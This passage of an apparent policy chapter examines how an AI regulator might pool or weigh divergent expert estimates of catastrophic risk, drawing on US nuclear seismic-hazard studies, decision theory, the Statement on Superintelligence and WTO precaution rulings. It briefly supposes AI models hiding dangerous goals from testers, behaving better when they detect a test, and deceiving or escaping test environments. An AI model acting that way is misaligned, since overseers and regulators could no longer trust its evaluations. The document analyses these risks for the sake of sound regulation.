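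The average also gives consistent answers when the regulator divides the risk into parts. Suppose two experts agree that a model carries a total risk of 1.01%. One attributes 1% to misuse and 0.01% to loss of control, while the other does the reverse. If the regulator averages their estimates for each risk and adds the results, it gets 1.01%. If it uses the geometric mean of odds, it gets about 0.1% for each risk and 0.2% in total. With the geometric mean, a regulator with a 1% limit would therefore refuse the model if it asked about total risk but approve it if it asked about each risk separately. This is awkward because there are good reasons to ask about them separately.

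The objection to averaging the experts' estimates is that one person can control the result. An expert who wants the model refused has a reason to say 20% instead of 2%, and an honest expert who misunderstands the question can distort the average just as much. An expert who wants the model approved has much less influence, because lowering an estimate from 0.1% to zero hardly changes the average.

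The **geometric mean of odds** treats errors in the two directions more evenly, because an expert who multiplies their odds by ten shifts the pooled odds by the same factor as one who divides them by ten. It also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose a safe model is ten times as likely to pass a certain test as a dangerous one, and the model under review passes. If every expert accepts this, each should divide their odds of catastrophe by ten, and the pooled odds then also fall by a factor of ten. The average gives 0.44% if the regulator updates the pooled figure, but 0.51% if the experts update their own estimates first. A defender of the average can reply that the weights should change too, because the pass was more surprising on the worried expert's view than on the others'. If the regulator adjusts the weights for this, the two calculations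 agree.

Estimates close to zero are a more serious problem for the geometric mean of odds. If the most optimistic expert said one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the pooled risk would fall from 0.3% to 0.03%. An estimate of zero would make the pooled risk zero, whatever the other four experts said. Nobody can reliably tell a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a billion in a case like this, so a meaningless difference would affect the regulator's decision.

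The **median** is the hardest of the three for one person to manipulate. An expert whose estimate is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating further. But the median would still be 0.1% if the two most worried experts both said 90%. With an odd number of experts, the median exceeds the regulator's limit only if a majority of the estimates do. Using it is therefore the same as holding a vote on whether the risk is too high, and the size of the minority's estimates has no effect. The median can also understate the total risk when the regulator divides it into parts. Suppose three experts each put a 2% risk on a different route to catastrophe and almost none on the other two. All three put the total at about 2%, but the median for every route is close to zero.

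All three formulas give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, which is too cautious if the experts have independent evidence. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, three equally reliable reviewers ran separate tests, and the combined results made it 96% likely that the model was safe. If each reviewer had reported only the 75% that their own test supported, all three formulas would have given 75%.

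The best formula therefore depends on why the experts disagree. If the 20% comes from a theory that might well be true, the regulator should probably use the average. If it comes from a slip or a badly worded question, the regulator should correct the mistake before pooling the estimates. Somebody has to examine the reasons behind the number to find out which it is, as American nuclear regulators learned from a dispute about earthquakes.

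### The rival earthquake studies of the 1980s

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know how violently the ground might shake. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that scientists disagree about where they could happen and how often. In 1982 the US Geological Survey suggested that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, have someone assess the chance of a large earthquake along the eastern seaboard.

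Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes the two studies that followed. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC also recommended that the industry do its own study, so a group of power companies funded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to examine 56 of the same sites.

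A seismic hazard study needs judgements about where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how large they can be. It also needs judgements about how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Analysts combine the two to calculate the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed any particular level. Livermore asked 11 individual experts about the earthquakes and five others about the shaking, then combined the answers of every possible pair of experts, one from each group. EPRI used six teams of scientists to assess the earthquakes, while its own analysts chose and weighted three models of the shaking.

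The two studies gave very different average risks for most sites, but their medians were much closer, according to *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). The US Department of Energy (DOE), which had its own nuclear sites to protect, investigated the difference. DOE (1992) lists results with and without Livermore's ground-motion Expert 5. The figures below give the shaking that a site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding in a year, as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity.

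| Study | Portsmouth, median | Portsmouth, mean | Savannah River, median | Savannah River, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Livermore, all experts | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Livermore without Expert 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

At Portsmouth, Ohio, leaving out one expert cut Livermore's mean by almost two thirds but barely changed its median. With that expert included, the mean was higher than the 85th percentile of Livermore's results (0.20) because a few extreme values pulled it up.

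There were specific reasons to doubt Expert 5. DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992) notes that outside specialists questioned how he had built a model for the eastern United States from western data, and how well it fitted recordings of eastern earthquakes compared with the other experts' models. Livermore itself had recognised that Expert 5's input could dominate the highest estimates, especially at sites on rock. Expert 5 later changed his model.

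But Expert 5 was only part of the explanation. At Savannah River, a site on soil in South Carolina, Livermore's mean without him was still more than three times EPRI's. Another cause was the way Livermore had questioned its other experts. Seismologists describe the frequency of earthquakes with the Gutenberg–Richter relationship,

log<sub>10</sub> *N* = *a* − *bm*

where *N* is the expected number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude *m*. Livermore had asked the experts for *a* and *b*, with a range of uncertainty for each. This sounds harmless, but the two numbers are linked. Suppose an expert is sure that a region has one earthquake of at least magnitude 4 a year, and thinks *b* is between 0.8 and 1.0. Then *a* must be 4*b*, and the expected number of earthquakes of at least magnitude 7 is between 0.001 and 0.004 a year. If an analyst forgets the link and combines the highest *a*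 with the lowest *b*, the upper figure becomes 0.025, about six times higher than anything the expert believes.

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned the experts again, this time in individual interviews instead of by questionnaire. It asked how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes and checked the answers against historical records. Sobel reports that the experts' preferred values changed little, but their ranges of uncertainty shrank significantly. The new answers about earthquake frequency alone cut the estimated mean risk of strong shaking (0.2 *g*) by a factor of five. New answers about ground motion cut it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. Together they made the estimate 5 to 30 times lower than in the original study.

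Meanwhile, DOE needed figures that it could use. The interim rule in DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) let its sites either keep some older values or combine the new studies. To combine them, a site would take the median from each study, leave out Expert 5, calculate the geometric mean of the two, and multiply it by 1.65 or 1.8 to allow for uncertainty. For Portsmouth this gives roughly

√(0.03 × 0.04) × 1.8 ≈ 0.06 *g*

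or less than a third of Livermore's original mean. DOE had chosen a formula that one extreme estimate could not dominate, and then raised the answer because it knew that a median understates the effect of uncertainty. It did not keep this compromise. A later standard, DOE's *Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Criteria* (2002), requires the mean.

### The SSHAC process

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, to recommend a better method. The committee concentrated on how to conduct future studies, although some participants wanted it to work out which of the two existing ones was right. It concluded that the differences between studies came mainly from procedure, and much less from the science. Experts had not had enough time to challenge each other in person, nobody had clear responsibility for the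 combined result, and analysts had often decided to weight everyone equally before they knew whether that made sense.

The committee's most useful idea was to separate roles that people had been mixing up. A **proponent** argues for a particular hypothesis, as scientists often do in their own papers. An **evaluator** listens to the proponents, questions them, and decides how much credence each hypothesis deserves, including any that the evaluator personally favours. The same person can do both jobs at different times, but everyone has to know which one they are doing. (A resource expert, who knows a particular set of data, can also answer questions without evaluating anything.)

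Asking experts to act as evaluators can change their risk estimates a great deal. Suppose the five AI experts agree that the risk is 20% if models can hide dangerous goals from their testers, and 0.1% if they cannot. As a proponent of the hypothesis that models can hide such goals, the worried expert says 20%. As an evaluator, the same expert might give that hypothesis a 25% chance of being true, which makes the risk 5.1%. If the other four each give it a 5% chance, their estimates become 1.1%. The average is now 1.9%, the median 1.1% and the geometric mean of odds 1.5%, so a regulator with a 1% limit would refuse the model under any of the formulas. With other figures, the regulator might approve the model or the formulas might still disagree, but the experts would at least be arguing about one identifiable hypothesis.

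Peer reviewers check whether the study followed a sound process and considered the full range of views, but they do not supply estimates. The committee preferred them to take part from the beginning, particularly in complex studies, because a reviewer who sees only the final draft can do little about a badly run workshop. It admitted that reviewers involved throughout lose some of their independence.

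A person or small team, called the technical integrator, is responsible for the combined result. The committee defined four levels of study. In the first three, the integrator personally evaluates the evidence after reading the literature (Level 1), contacting proponents (Level 2) or bringing them together to debate (Level 3). Level 4 adds a panel of evaluators and a facilitator to run it. The committee thought most issues did not justify a panel and warned that using many experts does not guarantee a better answer.

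The aim at every level is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the interpretations that informed specialists would give. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) loosely describes the center as the median of the credible models, the range as how far they spread, and the body as the shape of the distribution. The experts therefore do not have to agree on one answer. In the committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model they would use, but their answers were remarkably similar when the committee asked them to divide weights among all the models.

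Budnitz and colleagues also had a method for dealing with outliers, whom they defined as experts who hold a view far from everyone else's and cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. One expert in an earlier study was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity could occur throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a weight of 1/5. But the panel is supposed to represent all informed specialists, so if only one in 100 of them would agree, the view should get a weight of 1/100.

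In the AI example, giving the 20% estimate a weight of 1/100 would reduce the average from 4.2% to 0.5%, and the regulator would approve the model. It would refuse if the weight were more than about 3.5%, or 1 in 28. The method replaces an argument about formulas with the question of how many informed experts would put the risk that high, which a survey could help to answer. Existing surveys of AI researchers do not answer it. The AI Impacts results suggest that alarm about AI in general is not an outlier position, but that survey did not cover the approval of a particular model.

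The answer would also depend on whether the regulator counts safety researchers, machine-learning academics or both as informed. A popular view can be wrong. Under the 1/100 rule, the theory that bacteria cause ulcers would at first have received very little weight unless its supporters had convinced the panel that their evidence was solid.

The NRC's current guidance is worded slightly differently, which may help with this. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213, 2018) refers to the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". Whether an interpretation is defensible depends on the arguments for it, so a rare view with good evidence should be included. But someone still has to judge the arguments. Hanks and colleagues point out that the original guidelines give no way of measuring whether a study has achieved its aim, so a regulator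 could follow every step and not know whether it had captured the right range of views.

Regulators have nevertheless found the process useful enough to keep. The NRC lists applications in the United States, Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, and analysts have used the process for volcanic hazards as well as earthquakes.

### What seismology has that AI risk lacks

An AI regulator could fairly easily copy the roles and the workshops, but it would not have comparable data. When Livermore questioned its experts for the second time, it gave them curves based on 30 to 40 years of instrumental measurements and about 300 years of historical records. The Gutenberg–Richter relationship links the frequency of small earthquakes to that of large ones. If *b* is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. A region with ten earthquakes a year of at least magnitude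 4 should have one of at least magnitude 7 about every 100 years. This estimate is based on recorded earthquakes, although it could be badly wrong if the region's faults cannot produce one that large.

AI researchers have no equivalent. They can count how often models deceive their testers or break out of a test environment, but nobody knows whether 1,000 such incidents imply one catastrophe, ten or none. This makes outliers much harder to deal with. Critics of Expert 5 could compare his model with earthquake recordings and argue that it fitted them poorly. If one expert says approving an AI model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and another says 0.01%, there is no record of smaller catastrophes that could show the first figure to be too high or the second too low.

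Studying a fault also does not change how it behaves, whereas a model might behave better when it detects a test, and an attacker will look for a way round any safeguard that the regulator approves. The committee hoped that the results of a hazard study would stay valid for five to ten years unless important new information appeared. But a developer may replace a frontier model within months, and the new one may have abilities that nobody considered when estimating the risk of the old one.

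Budnitz and colleagues also needed expert judgement because, as they admitted, scientists did not understand what causes earthquakes in much of the eastern United States. Some steps towards an AI catastrophe do produce usable data, such as the rate at which red teams defeat a model's safeguards. But AI experts mostly have to guess how frequent events relate to rare ones, a link that seismologists can estimate from data.

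### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, see the lack of data as a reason to keep these probabilities out of policy altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that policymakers should trust a probability only if there is a good reason behind it, and consider three possible kinds of reason.

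A forecaster could base an estimate of the risk of human extinction by AI on past experience, a theory or their own judgement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident because there have been millions of similar drivers, but no set of past events is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Physicists can use theory to calculate the probability of some events that have never happened, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting unique or very rare events. They think a precise-looking percentage therefore makes a guess seem more scientific than it is.

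Suppose a forecaster says 1% for events that have a 0.1% chance of happening. Under the common quadratic score, this tenfold exaggeration adds an average penalty of only (0.01 − 0.001)<sup>2</sup> = 0.000081 per question. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, over 100 times as much. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent overall record and still be wildly wrong about rare disasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some support to this worry, since accuracy on its short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

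Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that an expert's hunch is not such an explanation. This matters most when a restriction imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly, as a ban on openly releasing model weights would.

One reply is that a regulator who writes down no probability still acts on one. If approval brings 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, an official who approves the model is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Leaving out the number only makes that assumption harder to criticise. Words such as "unlikely" are no more reliable than numbers, and they can hide disagreement, because one reviewer may mean 0.1% and another 10%. The blogger Scott Alexander argues (*In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, 2024) that a probability is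 a convenient way to state a belief and is not meant to show how much information lies behind it. People can say 50% both for a fair coin and for a question they know almost nothing about.

This is a good defence of asking experts for numbers, but a weaker one of acting on them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that a percentage is a clear way to state a hunch and still object to a government banning something because of that hunch. Pooling bad hunches will not produce a good estimate, and an average of 4.2% makes five people's guesses look more authoritative than they are.

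Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about existential risk, but a regulator can ask a narrower question. If it asks about the misuse of one particular model, it can measure several of the steps that lead to an attack, so it has some of the experience they ask for. It has much less for loss of control, so their objection mostly still applies there. The regulator should probably use a pooled estimate of that risk to show where the experts disagree, and should not treat it as a measurement.

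Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A regulator can look for such a policy with the same arithmetic. Suppose releasing the model only to vetted customers would be worth 0.6 units instead of 1 and would cut the risk to a twentieth. The expected value of this limited release is 0.6 − 5*P*, where *P* is still the pooled risk of a full release.

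| Pooled risk of a full release | Value of full release | Value of limited release |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (average) | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| 0.3% (geometric mean of odds) | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| 0.1% (median) | +0.9 | +0.6 |

The limited release is better than a refusal under all three formulas. The regulator gives up about 0.3 units by being cautious if the median is right, but avoids an expected loss of 3.2 if the average is right, so it does not have to decide which formula is correct. The most worried expert would still object, because at a risk of 20% even the limited release has an expected value of −0.4.

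## Letting a credible minority block approval

The expert who put the risk at 20% in the last example would object even to a limited release. Pooling can override that objection, but under a minority block the objection could stop the release, depending on how many objections the regulator requires.

Suppose a regulator asks 20 credible reviewers whether a model's risk exceeds its limit. Two say yes, 14 say no, and four say they can't tell.

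- Under a **single veto**, one credible objection is enough, so the regulator refuses.
- Under a **fractional block**, a set share of the reviewers has to object. If the share is 20%, or four reviewers, the two objections fall short and the regulator approves.
- Under a **consensus rule**, a large majority has to support approval. If the majority is 85%, or 17 reviewers, the 14 supporters fall short and the regulator refuses.

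If all 20 reviewers answered yes or no, this fractional block and this consensus rule would always give the same result, since four objections leave only 16 supporters. The rules differ only when some reviewers can't tell, because the fractional block in effect counts those reviewers in favour of approval and the consensus rule counts them against it. Many honest reviewers may be unable to judge loss-of-control risk, so this difference could matter more than the exact percentage.

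### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, proposed a consensus rule. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the signatories, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation.

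Before applying this rule, a regulator would have to decide what counts as superintelligence and what counts as a "broad" consensus among scientists. Hardin's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, but the statement refers to "essentially all" of them. A system might meet the first definition years before the second. The signatories also don't say which scientists have to agree, or how many. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed with the fairly mild claim that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which would fall short of a broad consensus if "broad" means 90%.

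The verb matters too. A 2026 declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions but requires consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely. A scientist who thinks a careful developer could do it, but expects the actual developers to cut corners, could support lifting the ban under this wording though not under the original.

Russell defended the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI policy earlier in 2025, thought it was counterproductive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, recounts the argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign. As Mowshowitz understands him, stopping everyone would take a global organisation with almost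 unchecked power. Ball also did not see how existing research could continue under an "until proven safe" condition, and said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said never. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That is a sensible reading of the condition, but it doesn't specify whose estimate of the risk should count.

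Ball was right that the details are unpleasant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a ban would involve. It would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility, and governments would restrict some AI research. Scher and colleagues admit that this would mean forgoing useful technology and creating some openings for authoritarian control, perhaps for decades, but they still prefer it to a race.

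Some members of Congress have taken up the idea. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill, quotes the statement's two conditions. But the bill's moratorium on building new AI data centres would last until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set up its rules and model reviews. It is much easier for an official to tell whether Congress has passed a law or an agency has opened than whether scientists have reached a consensus.

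### Judging each option by the worst credible estimate

One argument for giving a single expert a veto comes from decision theory. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. If they avoid betting on red there because they think it is less likely than 50%, they should prefer the second urn when betting on black.

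In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does explain it, called **maximin expected utility**. The decision-maker has a set *C* of probabilities instead of just one, and values each option *a* by its lowest expected utility on any of them:

*V*(*a*) = min<sub>*p* in *C*</sub> *E<sub>p</sub>*[*u*(*a*)]

The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest *V*. In the second urn, the worst case for a bet on either red or black is that there are few balls of that color, so both bets look worse than a bet on the first urn.

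An argument for refusing a frontier model follows if the set contains every credible expert's estimate:

1. The regulator has no good grounds for giving one credible estimate more weight than another.
2. Without such grounds, it should judge each option by its expected value on the worst credible estimate.
3. On that basis, refusal is better than approval.

The five experts' estimates ranged from 0.01% to 20%. With the same benefit of 1 and loss of 100, the maximin score for approval uses the highest estimate and is 1 − 100 × 0.2 = −19. Refusal scores 0, so the regulator refuses. With this benefit and loss, approval has a positive score only if every estimate is below 1%, so a single expert with an estimate above 1% is enough to block it.

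Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if following this rule with some set of probabilities. This makes the rule coherent, but the regulator still has to decide which probabilities to put in the set. Premise 1 is also open to doubt, since a regulator that has tested its experts' calibration, or asked how many informed specialists share each view, has some grounds for giving the views unequal weights.

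Maximin's exclusive focus on the worst estimate sounds extreme, but in this case a much milder rule gives almost the same answer. Suppose the regulator gave 95% of the weight to the lowest estimate and 5% to the highest. Approval would score

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × (−19) ≈ −0.01

so it would still be very slightly worse than refusal. Most of the work is done when the regulator lets the 20% estimate into the set at all.

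### The risk of refusing

The example has so far assumed that refusal carries no risk. Suppose another credible expert thinks refusal would let a less careful rival develop such a model first, and gives it a 25% chance of leading to an equal catastrophe. Refusal now scores −25 at worst. If the highest estimate for the risk of approval is still 20%, approval scores −19 at worst, so under the same cautious rule the regulator should approve. Any estimate above 19% for the risk of refusal would reverse the decision.

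Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They conclude that a halt has to be global. Someone who thinks a global halt is politically impossible could use the same estimate to argue for letting a careful American company go ahead.

Refusing to approve one model is much less drastic than a national pause, though. It adds to the risk only if it helps a less careful rival get ahead, and every applicant has a reason to say that it would. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. The regulator should therefore apply the same credibility filter to experts who predict a dangerous rival as to those who predict a dangerous model.

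Maximin also has a less obvious defect. It can take the worst case for both options from an expert who thinks the decision hardly matters. Suppose Expert X puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if the regulator approves and zero if it refuses. Expert Y puts it at 24% after approval and 25% after refusal.

| | Approve | Refuse | Change due to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | −19 | 0 | −19 |
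| Expert Y | −23 | −25 | +2 |
| Worst case | −23 | −25 | |

Maximin leads to approval because −23 is better than −25. Both figures come from Y, who thinks approval would be a slight improvement, so X's view that it would be a terrible mistake has no influence on the result.

A regulator can avoid this by first comparing the options within each expert's view. If X is right, approving the model is 19 units worse than refusing it. If Y is right, refusing is 2 units worse than approving. A regulator that wants to minimize its largest possible mistake would therefore refuse. This rule, called minimax regret, fits an approval decision better because it uses the risk that approval adds. Its own flaw is that adding a third option can change how the regulator ranks the first two.

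### False alarms and shared mistakes

Even good reviewers sometimes object to a safe model. If each one does so 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers objects is

1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>

This comes to 23% for five reviewers, 64% for 20 and about 95% for 60. A regulator that gave each of 60 reviewers a veto would refuse nearly every safe model. Adding reviewers would make its decisions worse, even though consulting more experts ought to improve them.

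Requiring several objections greatly reduces false alarms, but the regulator will also approve dangerous models more often. How much more often depends on how easy the danger is to see. The table gives the results for 20 independent reviewers.

| Objections needed | Regulator refuses a safe model | Regulator approves a dangerous model that each reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting | Regulator approves a dangerous model that each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting |
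|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.0001% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.002% | 39% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 87% |

Requiring four objections is clearly best when the danger is fairly visible, but four reviewers will seldom object to a danger that only an unusual specialist would notice. Suppose that one model in 100 is dangerous and would certainly cause a catastrophe if approved, with the same benefit of 1 and loss of 100. The average loss from mistakes on a hard-to-spot danger would then be 0.76 units per model if one objection blocked approval, 0.65 if it took two and 0.87 if it took four. A regulator might therefore reasonably require fewer objections for loss of control, where the warning signs are subtle, than for a kind of misuse that most reviewers know how to test for.

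The calculation changes if reviewers share evidence. Suppose the 20 reviewers form four groups of five, and the members of each group rely on the same experiment and always agree. The chance that somebody objects to a safe model falls from 64% to 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 19%. This helps companies, but it leaves the public less protected because the chance that nobody spots the subtle danger rises from 12% to 66%.

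Under a fractional block, shared evidence has the opposite effect and makes false alarms more likely. One group's mistake now produces five objections, enough to meet a threshold of four, so each group effectively has a veto. The chance of refusing a safe model rises from 1.6% to 19%. The regulator can prevent this by counting independent lines of evidence instead of people, as the last step of the credibility filter requires.

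The false-alarm problem is the reverse of the **unilateralist's curse**, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. If ten laboratories could each publish instructions for making a dangerous virus, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that this would be safe, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would publish. This can happen without malice, because it takes only one overly optimistic laboratory. When a single reviewer can veto a model, the most pessimistic reviewer determines the outcome, so the regulator approves too few models.

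Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should take the others' judgement into account before acting alone. A lone objector should ask why 19 colleagues who saw the same evidence did not object. If they may have missed something, the objector should show it to them, and persuading three of them would produce enough objections for a fractional block. If the only difference the objector can find is a gloomier impression of the same results, the objection is more likely to be a false alarm.

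AI companies are subject to the original unilateralist's curse, since the boldest of them decides when a dangerous kind of model first appears. This is a good reason to give some outside body the power to block models. But a veto that applies in only one country would block some safe models there and leave the boldest developer elsewhere free to proceed.

### The precautionary case and three objections

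The law professor Matthew Tokson argues for precaution in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), a Lawfare essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to keep probabilities of extinction out of policy. Tokson points out that governments already act on risks that nobody can calculate precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and the probabilities are uncertain, he thinks policymakers should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If they waited for exact numbers, it might be too late to act.

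He also argues that experts' estimates have some basis. A forecaster can split extinction by AI into steps, look for precedents for each one, estimate its probability, and multiply the results. There are precedents to draw on: AI already outperforms people in some areas, existing systems have pursued goals their designers did not want, and humans have driven less capable species to extinction. This method makes the reasoning easier to check, but it may not narrow the answer much. If reasonable people put the probability of each of three steps anywhere between 20% and 80%, the product could range from 0.8% to 51%.

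Tokson's essay supports a weaker measure than a minority veto. He relies on what he calls a majority of AI experts, who put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an estimate, depending on the wording of the question, so it is doubtful that most experts hold this view. He also accepts that a regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it impeded were likely to outweigh the harms. He had in mind SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. Someone could accept his argument for such a law and still not want one expert to be able to stop a release.

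The most familiar objection to precaution is that it leads to paralysis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because all of them carry risks. In the example of the careless rival, a veto over approval and a veto over refusal would leave the regulator with nothing it could do. A defender of precaution can reply that this happens only if credible experts see a comparable catastrophe on both sides. If the worst result of refusal is that a company loses a year's revenue, the regulator can refuse without contradiction. But if there are credible catastrophes on both sides, maximin is little help, and the regulator will have to weigh how likely each one is.

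A minority block also means losing the model's benefits, such as help for doctors and for programmers repairing security flaws. The usual reply is that society can enjoy a delayed benefit later but cannot undo a catastrophe. This is a strong argument for a short delay. If six months of further tests give up a tenth of the benefit, or 0.1 units, they are worthwhile if they reduce the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. The argument is much weaker for an indefinite block. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the statement's two conditions. The credibility filter helps prevent indefinite blocks because objectors have to name a finding that would change their minds.

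**Strategic dissent** is probably the hardest of the three to handle. A company could gain a great deal by getting one sympathetic reviewer onto the panel that examines its rival's model, and an activist who opposes all frontier AI could object every time. If one reviewer can veto approval and the risk limit is 1%, such a person can block a model with an estimate of 1.1%, whereas changing the outcome under averaging would take an implausibly high estimate, which may attract suspicion.

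The regulator can count only credible objections, excluding people who have large stakes or give no reasons. But if one objector can block a release worth billions, the company's easiest route to approval is to have that person disqualified. An honest reviewer may also hesitate to report a 2% risk if that estimate alone would stop the release. A fractional block reduces both problems because no single estimate decides the outcome and disqualifying one person seldom changes it.

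### What trade and European law allow

Courts have had to decide whether a government may act on a minority scientific view. The best-known dispute began when the European Communities (EC), now part of the European Union, banned meat from cattle given growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under a WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, governments can choose their level of protection but must base their measures on a risk assessment. *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho et al., 2017) reproduces the main parts of two rulings by the WTO's Appellate Body.

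In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the Appellate Body held that a risk assessment does not have to reach a single conclusion or reflect the majority view. It said that most governments follow mainstream science, but "equally responsible and representative governments" may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially if the risk is life-threatening and seems clear and imminent.

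The EC still lost. Its studies suggested a general cancer risk from the hormones but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. Dr Lucier, a scientist whose opinion supported the EC, had not studied those residues either. The Appellate Body found that his opinion alone could not overturn the studies that did examine the residues, most of which found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly. The EC also feared that farmers would misuse the hormones. The Appellate Body agreed that misuse can count as a risk but found that the EC had not assessed it.

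An AI regulator could fail in the same way if it refused to approve a particular model because of general arguments that AI might cause a catastrophe. The expert who says 20% would need evidence about this model, or at least about models that share its relevant features.

The EC carried out 17 new studies and in 2003 made its ban on one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanent. A WTO panel consulted six scientists and ruled against the EC, sometimes following the majority of them and sometimes the opinion it found best supported. One of the six, Dr Cogliano, said that neither side had demonstrated its position on whether there was a safe level of the hormone, and that each was making an assumption. The dispute then returned to the Appellate Body as *US–Continued Suspension* (2008).

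The Appellate Body ruled that the panel had asked the wrong question. It should not have tried to work out who was right. It should have identified the science behind the ban and checked four things:

1. The science came from a qualified and respected source.
2. It had the rigour that the relevant scientific community expects, whether or not most scientists accepted the conclusion.
3. The reasoning was objective and coherent.
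4. The results gave enough support to the ban.

The Appellate Body overturned the panel's finding on the ban but did not decide whether the ban was lawful. Like the credibility filter, its test does not depend on how many people hold a view. The treaty does not cover AI models, so an AI regulator could only borrow the reasoning.

The EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, dealt with a similar question in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Denmark had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts what followed. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not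 justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, but the committee replied that it added nothing new. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, still withdrew the antibiotic's authorisation in December 1998, and Pfizer, the world's only producer, sued.

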